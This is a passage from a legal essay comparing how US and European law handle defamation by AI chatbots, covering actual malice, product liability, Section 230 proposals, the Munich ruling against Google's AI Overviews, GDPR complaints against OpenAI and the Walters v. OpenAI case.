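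Even if a chatbot doesn't fear lawsuits, the company behind it does, and Volokh predicts that voters would lose true answers about politicians as a result. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts apply the same standard whether they are protecting the speaker or the listener, so a speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice can't escape liability just because some people wanted to hear the lie. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the dispute is over honest mistakes, which the *Sullivan* rule protects partly for readers' benefit, and not over deliberate lies. If the standard is the same for speakers and listeners, the student's right to an answer about the senator comes with the actual malice rule.

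The case for one standard is stronger for a chatbot's first false answer, before anyone has complained. At that point there is no employee's belief to examine under the actual malice test, but a court can still ask whether the developer took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would expect developers to choose training material carefully, build filters that catch harmful claims, test thoroughly and keep updating the system as problems appear. They would also require warnings where the risk of defamation is high, but a warning would not excuse a bad design. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each would owe a duty suited to its role.

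Under this scheme, the senator who lost a donor in March, two months before his staff found the false answer, could recover the lost donation by showing that the developer had skipped a reasonable precaution, and the bookkeeper could recover for the loss of her job by showing the same. Neither could be sure of presumed damages without proving actual malice.

Chatbot users do have intentions, so Ayres and Balkin would mostly leave them under ordinary defamation law. They would treat a user who asks for damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, as acting with actual malice. They also think users should take reasonable steps to check an answer before spreading it, at least until hallucinations become rare enough for people to rely on the system. The duty to check is awkward in the senator's case because the student who posts about him is a citizen taking part in public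 debate, the kind of person Ayres and Balkin think the more forgiving standard should protect.

### The chatbot as a defective product

Ayres and Balkin say the right comparison is with a badly designed product, not a negligent journalist. Nina Brown, another law professor, had worked out that idea a year earlier in *Bots Behaving Badly*. She argues that defamation law depends on a state of mind that courts will struggle to find in a chatbot or its developers, while product liability already has ways of judging designers and manufacturers. In her introduction, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* post, she notes that software caused similar trouble before ChatGPT, when Google's autocomplete provoked lawsuits by suggesting words such as "rapist" and "fraud" in searches.

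Product law appeals to critics of the two standards because it does not consider whether the victim is famous. A carmaker whose brakes fail owes a film star no less than it owes a bus driver. One flaw in a chatbot, such as the lack of any check on invented convictions, may have produced the false answers about both the senator and the bookkeeper, and it is odd to treat that flaw as a wrong against the bookkeeper but not against the senator.

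Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, lists the design defects Brown has in mind: training a system on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accurate content, taking no steps to reduce hallucination, and failing to test. Brown also addresses whether a chatbot is a product at all, and the economic loss doctrine, which generally keeps purely financial losses out of product cases. Brown thinks a plaintiff can overcome both obstacles, though Kaminski expects some readers to doubt it.

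Brown proposes using product liability either as a separate claim or as a way of measuring fault inside a defamation case. The senator needs the separate claim, because if courts only use product law to decide whether a developer was negligent, as Volokh suggests, the bookkeeper gets a clearer way to prove her case but the senator still has to show actual malice. With a separate claim, both would win by proving that the design was defective and that the defect injured them.

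Courts have resisted treating information as a product. In *Winter*, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for a book that described poisonous mushrooms as edible. Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* treats that ruling as part of a tradition that protects practical information as well as political debate. But defamation has always been an exception, because the law has long held people liable for false statements about others.

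A 2025 ruling on a chatbot both supports and complicates the comparison with products. The mother of a boy who died by suicide sued Character Technologies, whose app let him talk with AI-generated characters. She alleged defects in both the app's design and its content. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge noted that ideas and expressions are not usually products, but let the design claims go ahead as product claims. A developer facing the senator would rely on that distinction, because he was hurt by a sentence and not by a feature of the app.

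The bigger obstacle is that the Supreme Court tends to look at the substance of a claim, whatever its name. Jerry Falwell, a television preacher, sued *Hustler* magazine over an obscene parody and won on a claim for emotional distress instead of libel. In 1988 the Court held that a public figure could not use such a claim to avoid proving actual malice. Kaminski regards Brown's proposal as "a sort of hack" to get round the same requirement, and she isn't sure it would survive *Counterman*, though she sees some room in the Court's reasoning. Brown's defenders could say that Falwell complained about what editors chose to print, whereas a design claim concerns choices that engineers made long before anyone mentioned the senator. That difference is real but may not be enough, since the senator's injury would still come from published words about a public official.

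### Who should pay for the errors

Both proposals appeal to the principle that a company that profits from a risky system should bear the cost of its mistakes. Ayres and Balkin want the law to make AI companies absorb the costs of the risks they impose on society. In *Redefining Defamation*, Kate Given, a student writing in the Columbia Undergraduate Law Review, proposes a hybrid standard under which developers would be at fault for training on unreliable sources and for distributing false information through their products. The second half of that standard would come close to making developers pay for every false answer.

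The principle supports strict liability, which goes further than a negligence rule. If a developer tests its chatbot well and it still invents a conviction for the bookkeeper, the developer has not been negligent and she bears the loss, though the company earns money from the system and she doesn't. Only strict liability would move that loss to the company. *Gertz* rules out strict liability for the press, and a developer with the same constitutional status would get the same protection, at least when the subject is a matter of public concern. So even the bookkeeper can't be sure of strict liability.

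### Two ways round the constitutional obstacle

State legislatures cannot waive the actual malice rule, so letting the senator sue under a lower standard would require either a court ruling that AI output lacks the protection newspapers have or a change to *Sullivan*.

Some scholars argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect AI outputs. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, places them in categories of expression that get less protection, such as the use of loudspeakers. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), by lawyers and AI researchers, argues against protecting the output of models such as GPT-4 and Claude. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case for protection mainly on the public's right to receive information, which doesn't depend on a human speaker.

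Lyons (2026) points out in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* that defamation is not protected speech. A court can therefore treat chatbot answers as protected in general and still let people sue over defamatory ones. That helps the bookkeeper, but the senator would have an ordinary defamation claim, which requires him to prove actual malice. To avoid that requirement, he needs a court to hold that an answer about him deserves less protection than the same words in a newspaper. A reporter who innocently repeated the chatbot's claim would then be safer than the company whose system invented it. Some people would find that sensible, but it's the reverse of the result AEI defends.

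The other way to get a single standard is to persuade the Supreme Court that *Sullivan* was wrong for everybody. Two justices already think the Court should reconsider it. In *Berisha v. Lawson* (2021), Shkelzen Berisha sued over a book that linked him to the Albanian mafia. Lower courts decided that he was a public figure, at least on the subject of Albanian weapons trafficking, and dismissed his case for lack of actual malice without ruling on whether the story was true. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

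Thomas (2021), in *Berisha v. Lawson*, objected that the actual malice rule for public figures has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. He also rejected one of the Court's reasons in *Gertz*, that public figures have voluntarily exposed themselves to the risk of defamation. He saw no reason why people who take on a greater risk of becoming victims should give up victims' remedies. The history he described doesn't support a single standard, though. He wrote that the common law considered libels against public figures more serious than others, which would give public figures more protection than private individuals.

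Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate dissent, focused more on what had changed since 1964. Large companies with fact-checkers and editors then dominated the press, and they had commercial reasons to be accurate. Now almost anyone can publish to the world, and the business model that paid for checking has weakened. He cited a count of trials over media publications for defamation, privacy and related claims, which fell from an average of 27 a year in the 1980s to three in 2017. Only about one jury award in three now survives an appeal. He wrote that under the actual malice rule as it has developed, "ignorance is bliss", because a publisher that doesn't investigate never acquires the knowledge that would make it liable.

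The fall in trials is weaker evidence than it seems, because newspapers closed and cases may have settled for reasons unrelated to actual malice. But the argument that the rule rewards ignorance fits AI developers well, because it can penalise those that test their systems. Gorsuch's worry about everyone having a soapbox fits less well, since a few large companies make the leading chatbots. In that respect they are somewhat like the press of 1964, though no editor checks each answer.

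Gorsuch also worried about who now counts as a public figure. He gave the example of a man whom a Tennessee court had treated as one partly because he promoted his jet ski business in an online forum. If courts read the category that broadly, a bookkeeper who argues with other bookkeepers online might also count as a public figure. One standard for everyone would at least spare her a dispute over her status.

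Five years later, the two justices still lack the votes to reconsider *Sullivan*. On June 29, 2026, the Court refused to hear a case in which Alan Dershowitz asked it to overrule that decision. Dershowitz, a lawyer who had defended President Trump at his 2020 impeachment trial, had sued CNN for $300 million over its coverage of his remarks there, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't revive Alan Dershowitz's $300 million suit against CNN* (2026). Thomas (2026), in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, dissented, and only Gorsuch joined him, which left them two votes short of the four needed to take a case and three short of the five needed to decide one.

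In October the Court also rejected an appeal by Roy Moore, a former chief justice of Alabama who lost a Senate race in 2017. A jury had awarded him $8.2 million over a television advertisement from that campaign. According to the Associated Press report *Supreme Court rejects Roy Moore's push to restore $8.2M defamation verdict*, in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, an appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not proved actual malice, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand. In *Justices Thomas and Gorsuch Criticize New York Times v. Sullivan*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh had doubted that five justices would agree with the *Berisha* dissents. So far he has been right, and as of December 2026 a senator who sues anyone *Sullivan* protects still has to prove actual malice.

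### Hallucinations as errors nobody can prevent

Lyrissa Lidsky is drafting the new Restatement of defamation with Robert Post. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue that hallucinations are inevitable, and in some instances even desirable, in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They would give developers the same "breathing space" for hallucinations that the press gets for its honest mistakes.

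To qualify for the allowance, developers would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and what risks they carry. They would also have to keep search records for a limited time, to help plaintiffs prove that a false answer damaged their reputation. A developer that did both would count as a distributor of information, like a bookshop, and would be liable for a defamatory statement only if it knew or should have known about it. Users who carelessly spread a hallucination would be liable for it, as journalists are when they rely on a source they shouldn't trust.

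The duty to keep records is the proposal's best idea for someone in the bookkeeper's position, because it addresses Goldberg's worry that such a person can't find out who asked about her. With search records, the bookkeeper could discover that the builder asked about her the day before he turned her down.

She might then have nobody to sue. A developer treated as a distributor would not be liable for what its chatbot told the builder in March if no one had complained before then and it had no other reason to know about the accusation. The builder would not be liable either, because he told nobody what he had read, though she could sue him if he had carelessly warned other builders about her. The records would help her against the developer mainly if the chatbot kept repeating the accusation after the developer had received notice, since she could then show who had seen it and when.

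The senator would also depend on notice, and could probably recover for harm that followed a complaint the developer ignored, much as he could under Volokh's notice-and-blocking rule. The two plaintiffs' positions would still differ slightly, because the bookkeeper might win by proving negligence, which isn't enough for the senator. The bookkeeper could do this by showing that the developer should have known, for instance because its own tests kept producing the same invented conviction and no one read the results.

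It is hard to see why victims should bear the harm from errors just because the errors are inevitable. Manufacturers know that a few items in every large batch will be faulty however careful they are, and product law commonly makes them pay for the resulting injuries as a cost of doing business. Lidsky and Daves can answer that faulty sentences differ from faulty bottles, because a company that fears lawsuits over sentences will also withhold true ones, which is why the Constitution tolerates errors by the press. That is a good answer for the senator, but it is much less convincing for an invented conviction in a private reply to one builder, and *Gertz* itself gave private individuals a remedy for errors that reasonable care would have prevented.

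Developers also differ from bookshops because their systems write the words. Lidsky and Daves point to how the law adjusted to the printing press, the telegraph and the internet, which suggests that they see distributor status as a policy for a new technology, not a literal description. On that view, the comparison with bookshops only has to produce good results. A court would have to decide whether it does, and the bookkeeper's loss in March is the strongest reason to think it does not.

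### Five conditions before anyone can sue

The James Madison Institute's proposal is stricter. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute wrote it, and he starts from the idea that chatbots usually transform what other people have written, so that Section 230 should normally protect the companies that offer them. James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) sets out an exception that applies only when five conditions are all met:

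- The chatbot made the claim up, and nobody can reasonably trace it to an existing record or source.
- The user did not ask for the falsehood, supply it or steer towards it.
- The provider received notice that identified the exact prompt and output and explained why the claim was false.
- The claimant suffered concrete harm to reputation or finances.
- The provider then failed to correct or remove the claim within a reasonable time.

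The proposal doesn't distinguish between public figures and private individuals. The senator and the bookkeeper would both have to meet all five conditions, and the senator would also have to show actual malice, which he could probably do with his unanswered complaint. A large public office may well be able to meet these requirements, but the bookkeeper would have trouble with the third condition because the exact prompt is in the builder's private conversation. Unlike Lidsky and Daves, Purnell doesn't ask developers to keep records for her. She would probably get nothing for the job she lost before she complained.

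The first condition excludes plaintiffs like Grybniak, who complain that a chatbot overstated a real document. It may also exclude people whom a system confused with a criminal of the same name, since the accusation comes from a genuine record about someone else. The second condition matters just as much, because it could exclude a typical case of AI defamation. Ayres and Balkin describe a user who asks a model to list someone's crimes and gets a list of crimes that never happened. Under Purnell's test, a developer could argue that this user had steered the system towards an accusation. Purnell distinguishes asking what is known about a person from telling a chatbot to invent a scandal, and the builder who asks whether a job applicant has any convictions falls somewhere in between.

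Purnell's use of Section 230 is the weakest part of the argument. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2024), by Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, opposes blanket immunity and ties whether immunity applies to the technical details of how a system works. If the chatbot made up the bookkeeper's conviction, it did so when it answered the builder. The question under the statute is who composed that answer, and nothing the bookkeeper later suffers or writes to the company can change that. Yet three of Purnell's conditions concern later events.

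Purnell defends his approach by pointing to scale. Congress passed Section 230 because internet services could not survive being treated as the publisher of everything on them, and he thinks the same is true of chatbots. He adds that hallucinations seem to be declining, so heavy liability could outlast the problem. These arguments support a new law better than they support his reading of existing law. He calls his test a possible fit with current doctrine, not a fixed prescription, and would prefer a statute to years of case-by-case litigation.

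### Words that mean nothing

Dan Burk goes furthest in the developers' favour. His article *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024) takes its title from a word for writing that has no meaning. James Grimmelmann, who teaches internet law, calls it in his course notes the "most pungent" version of the argument that AI outputs aren't meaningful enough to defame anyone. On that view, neither the bookkeeper nor the senator would recover anything from the developer, even if it had ignored their complaints, because there would be no defamatory statement.

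Most people's first reaction is that the builder understood the answer. He read that the bookkeeper had a fraud conviction, believed it and hired someone else. A reasonable reader can find a factual accusation in a sentence whether or not anyone intended it. Someone who accepts Burk's conclusion could reply that the reader supplies the meaning, so responsibility should begin with a person who adopts the claim and repeats it. The student who posted the answer about the senator would then be the first person responsible. But no one would be responsible for the harm to the bookkeeper, because the builder didn't repeat the claim.

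The argument could also hurt developers. If chatbot answers have no meaning, it is harder to argue that the First Amendment protects them as speech. *Intentionally Unintentional*, which argues against that protection, cites Burk's article. A court that agreed that the answers have no meaning and that the First Amendment does not protect them would dismiss the senator's defamation claim. But it would also remove the strongest objection to Brown's separate product claim, under which he would not have to prove actual malice.

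## The case for judging the statement and the harm instead of the person

A court can start with what the chatbot's answer claimed instead of who the victim is. It can ask whether the claim was false, how much damage it did and whether the public had good reason to hear about the subject. The victim's fame may affect the result, but it doesn't decide in advance what the victim must prove. The plurality that looked only at subject matter in 1971 favored a similar approach for the United States. Several other democracies already work this way, and in 2026 a German court applied such rules to Google's AI.

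### Fame as one factor

The European Court of Human Rights agrees with the U.S. Supreme Court that politicians must tolerate more criticism than other people. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), a Viennese magazine publisher had accused Bruno Kreisky, then the chancellor, of "the basest opportunism" for defending a party leader who had served in the SS. Austrian courts fined the publisher because he couldn't prove that the description was true. The European judges ruled unanimously for the publisher. They reasoned, much as Powell had in *Gertz*, that a politician knowingly opens himself to scrutiny.

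But they drew a narrower conclusion from it. They objected mainly that nobody can prove an opinion, and they didn't require politicians to show that a critic knew a factual claim was false. Under the court's case law, a journalist who gets a damaging fact wrong generally has to show good faith and reasonable checking, even when the subject is a minister.

*Axel Springer AG v. Germany* (2012) set out how national courts should weigh reputation against free speech. The tabloid *Bild* had reported that an actor known for playing a police superintendent on television was arrested for possessing cocaine at the Munich beer festival. German courts banned most of the coverage, and the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to five that this violated the publisher's freedom of expression. It told judges to consider whether the report contributes to a debate of general interest, how well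 known the person is, how they have dealt with the press before, how the publisher got the information and whether it is true, the report's content and consequences, and the severity of the penalty. It also held that the right to a private life protects against an attack on reputation only if the attack is sufficiently serious.

An invented fraud conviction rates badly on this list whether the victim is a senator or a bookkeeper, because it is false and serious. The senator's fame would matter more if the chatbot had accurately reported something embarrassing, since voters have a stronger claim to know it. The bookkeeper who campaigns against a stadium benefits most from this method, because a judge can give a little weight to her being slightly more public than her neighbours without treating her like a senator.

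The criteria fit an AI developer less well than a newspaper. *Bild* got its information from a police officer and a prosecutor, and a court could ask whether the newspaper was right to trust them. When a chatbot invents a conviction, there is no source for a court to assess.

### How much it hurt and why it was said

English law used to presume that a defamatory statement had caused harm. Since the Defamation Act 2013, claimants must show that publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the actual effect of the words, not just their meaning. Claimants who meet the threshold are in a strong position because they don't have to prove fault, and a defendant who relies on truth must prove it.

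The serious-harm threshold can favour a private individual without mentioning status. Only one person read the false claim that the bookkeeper had a conviction, but he was about to hire her, and she lost the job. The senator probably has no case if the student who asked about him read the answer, didn't believe it and told nobody. He has a much better one if the student posts the answer on a forum and a donor withdraws her support. *Lachaux* lets a judge infer serious harm from the gravity of an accusation and the number and kind of people who read it, but that doesn't solve the problem Goldberg raised, that some victims can't trace their readers.

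The 2013 Act also created a defence for statements on a matter of public interest, provided the defendant reasonably believed that publishing "the statement complained of" was in the public interest. This protects a newspaper's honest mistake about an unknown witness in a corruption trial as well as one about a senator. A developer may struggle to use the defence, because nobody at the company had any belief about the statement before the chatbot produced it. The company could reply that it believed answering questions about politicians was generally in the public interest, but the Act refers to the particular statement. If courts read it that way, a developer would be more exposed to liability in England than the newspapers the defence was written for.

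Most Australian states and territories adopted a similar serious harm test and public interest defence from 2021. Australia's High Court had already rejected the American approach to political speech in *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997), a suit by a former prime minister of New Zealand. The court recognised a defence for publishers who act reasonably when they publish material about government and politics to the public. This defence protects political discussion without making politicians prove what the publisher knew.

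Canada's Supreme Court considered and rejected the actual malice rule in *Hill v. Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1995). A lawyer for the church had accused Casey Hill, a government lawyer, at a press conference of misleading a judge and breaching orders to keep documents sealed. The accusations were unfounded, and a jury awarded Hill 1.6 million Canadian dollars. Justice Peter Cory thought it was not too much to ask people to find out whether the allegations they publish are true.

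Fourteen years later, in *Grant v. Torstar Corp.* (2009), the same court decided that Canadian law had become too hard on publishers. A businessman who wanted to expand his private golf course had sued a newspaper for reporting his neighbours' suspicion that he was using political influence to get approval. The court created a defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest. A publisher that can't prove a statement is true can still win by showing that it tried diligently to verify it. Judges consider how serious the allegation is, how urgent the story was, how reliable the source was and whether the publisher asked the subject for his side.

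The Canadian defence is easier to adapt to a developer than the English one because it depends on verification rather than belief. It calls for more checking when an accusation is more serious, and an engineer can turn that into a design rule. For example, a chatbot could look for a source before it attributes a crime to a named person, but skip that step when asked where the person went to school.

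### The fraud claims against two publishers

German courts protect reputation under a general right of personality, which companies also have in a more limited form. In the first half of 2026, a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries used this right against Google. When someone typed the publisher's shop name into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". On January 20, a search for the two together produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary results. It said the business was "known for dubious business practices" and advised readers what to do. It also listed signs of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and changing names to avoid being identified. Six days later, the overview for a second search also listed bills for phone calls that never took place.

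The system had confused the publishers with other businesses. The first source in both summaries was a law firm's article that mentioned neither company. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they resubmitted the complaint through its online form. A search on February 10 produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

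On May 28 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled largely for the publishers, treating Google's AI overviews as Google's own statements. Google had argued that its overview merely displayed other people's information. It relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine has to act only once someone has alerted it to an obvious violation of the law. But the AI had summarised its sources in its own words, arranged them under headings that none of the sources used, and answered the user's question with a "Yes". Above all, the overviews contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

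The 2018 rule also rested on practical reasons that the Munich court thought did not apply to AI Overviews. The Federal Court of Justice had feared that a duty to check every linked page would threaten search engines, which people need to find anything online. The Munich judges answered that people can find things without AI Overviews, and that Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on. They added that limiting Google's duty to obvious violations would leave a gap in the law, because the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites over accusations those websites had never made.

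Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if further research would refute it. German press law already protects people from headlines that mislead readers who read only the front page, and the judges applied the same reasoning to an overview that makes sense on its own. They also saw nothing in the overviews to suggest that the content was unreliable. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone distrusted the summaries and checked every link.

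A clearer warning might therefore have helped Google, though probably not enough. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that overviews now end with a note in small grey type that AI responses may include mistakes, though the judgment doesn't make clear whether the note was there in January. The firm doubts that a warning so easy to miss would change the result.

The official German text of the ruling, LG München I (2026), also states that an order to stop doesn't depend on fault, so the publishers didn't have to prove that anyone at Google was careless or knew the claims were false. The court said that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

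The judges also assigned the burden of proof based on how damaging each accusation was. Google had to prove that the publishers demanded money from people who had already paid, because that claim could seriously hurt the publishers' business. A handful of anonymous customer reviews didn't prove it. The overviews had also linked the publishers to a debt collection company. The court thought this much less damaging, since ordinary companies use debt collectors, so it required the publishers to prove the claim false. They didn't, and they lost on that point.

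The court classified the sentence about "dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. Google still lost because the opinion rested on a false connection to other firms. The judges also gave less weight to an algorithm-generated opinion, since it expressed no one's conviction and mainly served Google's business. An American court that accepted Volokh's argument about readers' rights would probably not give the speech less weight for these reasons.

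### What the order does

The order bans eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, and the ban is not confined to Germany. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, or detention of its managers if it doesn't pay, and must pay 80 per cent of the costs. By the time of the hearing, Google's system was producing different summaries, including one that told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court thought this insufficient because the old accusations might come back and Google hadn't signed an undertaking with a penalty attached.

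The publishers got no money because they had asked only for an interim injunction. German law generally requires intent or negligence for damages, but not for an order to stop a falsehood. This distinction makes the German approach attractive, because an order not to repeat an invented conviction threatens speech less than the damages in *Sullivan* did. The threat still isn't trivial, since a system that words its answers differently each time may break the order without anyone at the company intending it.

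The ruling isn't final, but the publishers can already enforce the injunction. In June Google announced that it would appeal, as Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. It had a month to do so, and TCI Law did not know whether it had. Google called the errors "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

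In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, after Grok's public account on X posted that Campact, a German political campaign association, received government funding. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* records that the association sued over the false statement, and heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must ensure its AI no longer makes the claim. In the United States, a campaign group suing over a statement about its finances would probably be a public figure and have to prove actual malice. Campact won an order to stop the claim in Hamburg, and publishers that were much less political later won one in Munich.

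German courts don't always rule against the companies. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes a Frankfurt decision from the same month as the Hamburg order. The court accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview but dismissed a case in which the overview was not false. In June 2026 a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a form of search result when a perfume maker complained, in a trademark case, that they mentioned its brands beside cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that this decision doesn't necessarily contradict the Munich one. Every statement in the Berlin overviews had a link to a matching search result, while the Munich overviews contained accusations that no source had made. If later courts follow that distinction, a developer would have more protection when its system accurately summarises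 a bad source than when it invents a crime, whoever the victim is.

### A duty to be accurate about everyone

European data protection law covers only human beings, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it, but the senator and the bookkeeper could if they lived in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, treats any information about an identifiable person, even false information, as personal data. Companies that process such data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. People can demand a correction, complain to a national regulator and, if a violation harmed them, claim compensation. Regulators can impose fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

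The duty of accuracy also covers information about famous people. Fame matters when someone asks a search engine to remove links to true information, because the public may have a stronger interest in a politician's past than in a shopkeeper's. But in a 2022 case about two managers of investment companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that the public's interest in information can't justify keeping a link once someone has shown that a significant part of the linked content is false.

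Noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has filed complaints against OpenAI on behalf of both a public figure and a private individual. The first, in April 2024, was for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about him but couldn't correct the date. In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust its model and pay a fine.

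ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web, but Noyb argued that the falsehood might still be in the model. Regulators disagree about whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model doesn't store such data, while the European Data Protection Board said later that year that it depends on the model. The disagreement affects what a regulator can order a company to do to the model itself, but an answer that names Holmen and accuses him of murder is information about him on either view.

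The route has practical weaknesses. When a company has its main European base in one country, that country's regulator usually leads the case. Austria's regulator passed the date-of-birth complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European subsidiary. Noyb directed Holmen's complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping Norway would keep it. The law also requires only reasonable steps, so a company can argue that it can't guarantee the accuracy of every sentence its system produces. Still, Holmen could complain without showing that anyone else had read the answer, whereas the bookkeeper could not have done so in an American court if she alone had read hers.

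### Fake sexual images

The United States has also adopted a rule for images that ignores fame. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers "digital forgeries", meaning images that were made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from real ones. Among adults, a film star and a schoolteacher have the same protection, although the two may not face the same risk. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children.

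For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what is shown in a public or commercial setting, and that what the image depicts "is not a matter of public concern". This last condition may make the person's public role relevant again. A defendant could argue that a realistic fake of a senator in bed with a lobbyist falls within the exception for matters of public concern, because what it shows would interest voters if it were true. A court could answer that the public has no legitimate interest in sex that never took place. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the exception would protect a false image because its subject was important. The offence that covers images of children has no public concern exception.

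The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. The removal provisions have no exception for matters of public concern, so the senator can have the image taken down even if a prosecutor couldn't convict the person who posted it.

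The Act applies to people who publish images and to services that host them, and it doesn't create a general claim against the developer of the image generator. It also avoids one constitutional difficulty by leaving out images that nobody would mistake for real, which would have excluded the parody of Jerry Falwell. A false sentence about a senator is harder to regulate than a fake nude because the sentence may be an honest error in a discussion of his work, while the image hardly ever is.

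### Sorting subjects instead of people

Courts that judge the statement have to decide whether its subject is of public interest, instead of whether the person is a public figure. Powell rejected this approach in *Gertz*, partly because he doubted that judges should decide case by case which subjects matter to self-government. The Canadian defence partly answers his other objection, that private individuals deserve more protection, because a publisher who writes about a newsworthy private individual still has to check the facts.

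Chatbots make it harder to sort public matters from private ones. A newspaper story has one text and one audience, so a judge can decide what it was about. A chatbot might give the same false answer about a bookkeeper to a builder who is hiring and to a reporter investigating fraud in the building trade. An American court that looked at context, as the Supreme Court did with a confidential credit report in 1985, might find a private matter in the first conversation and a public one in the second. The developer wouldn't know which rule applied until somebody asked why each user had asked the question.

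Sorting by seriousness is more workable. A system can detect that it is about to accuse a named person of fraud much more reliably than it can tell whether the user has a good civic reason for asking, and a court can recognise the accusation just as easily. The Munich court's treatment of the debt collection claim is an example of this approach. It can't settle every case, since calling a senator corrupt is both a grave accusation and an ordinary part of politics. A rule that made developers very cautious about grave accusations would also affect true ones.

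American states could adopt some of this without a change in constitutional law, for example by requiring every plaintiff to prove serious harm, though that would hurt people who can't find out who read the statement about them. Under *Sullivan*, a senator would still have to prove actual malice, however grave the accusation.

An order to stop repeating the falsehood may be the part of the German approach most likely to succeed in the United States. Many American courts will now forbid someone to repeat a statement after a court has found it false and defamatory, although the tradition against banning speech in advance remains strong. The Supreme Court took a case on such orders, *Tory v. Cochran* (2005), but the plaintiff died and the Court left the main question open. It also hasn't decided whether a public official could get such an order without proving actual malice. In a 1985 opinion,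 Justice White similarly suggested that the Court could have limited damages instead of making officials' burden of proof almost impossible to meet.

European victims can't easily enforce their judgments in the United States. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as much as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law. A European politician could therefore win an order at home against an American developer, under rules that take little account of his fame, and then have to prove actual malice to enforce it in California. The Munich order still has force where Google does business in Europe.

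## What the distinction has changed in court so far

American judges have ruled on the substance of only three known defamation claims against AI developers, brought by Mark Walters, Robby Starbuck and James Keene. The courts treated all three as public figures. Walters lost. Starbuck and Keene have survived the developer's first attempt to end their cases but have not yet had to prove anything. People and businesses more like the bookkeeper have also sued, but no published ruling has decided whether a developer was at fault in one of their cases. The difference between actual malice and negligence has had few chances to change a result and has not yet done so.

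### Walters v. OpenAI

The false statement about Walters reached one person. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link he gave it, according to the ABA Journal. After more questions, it produced a summary that named Walters as the man accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its media spokesmen, so Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt the story. He knew within about 90 minutes that it was false, and he never published it.

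OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case before either side gathered evidence. The Gwinnett County Superior Court refused in January 2024, and its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. The case moved on to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. OpenAI evidently expected Walters's fame to matter, because the statement of facts in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) opens by calling him a nationally known public figure.

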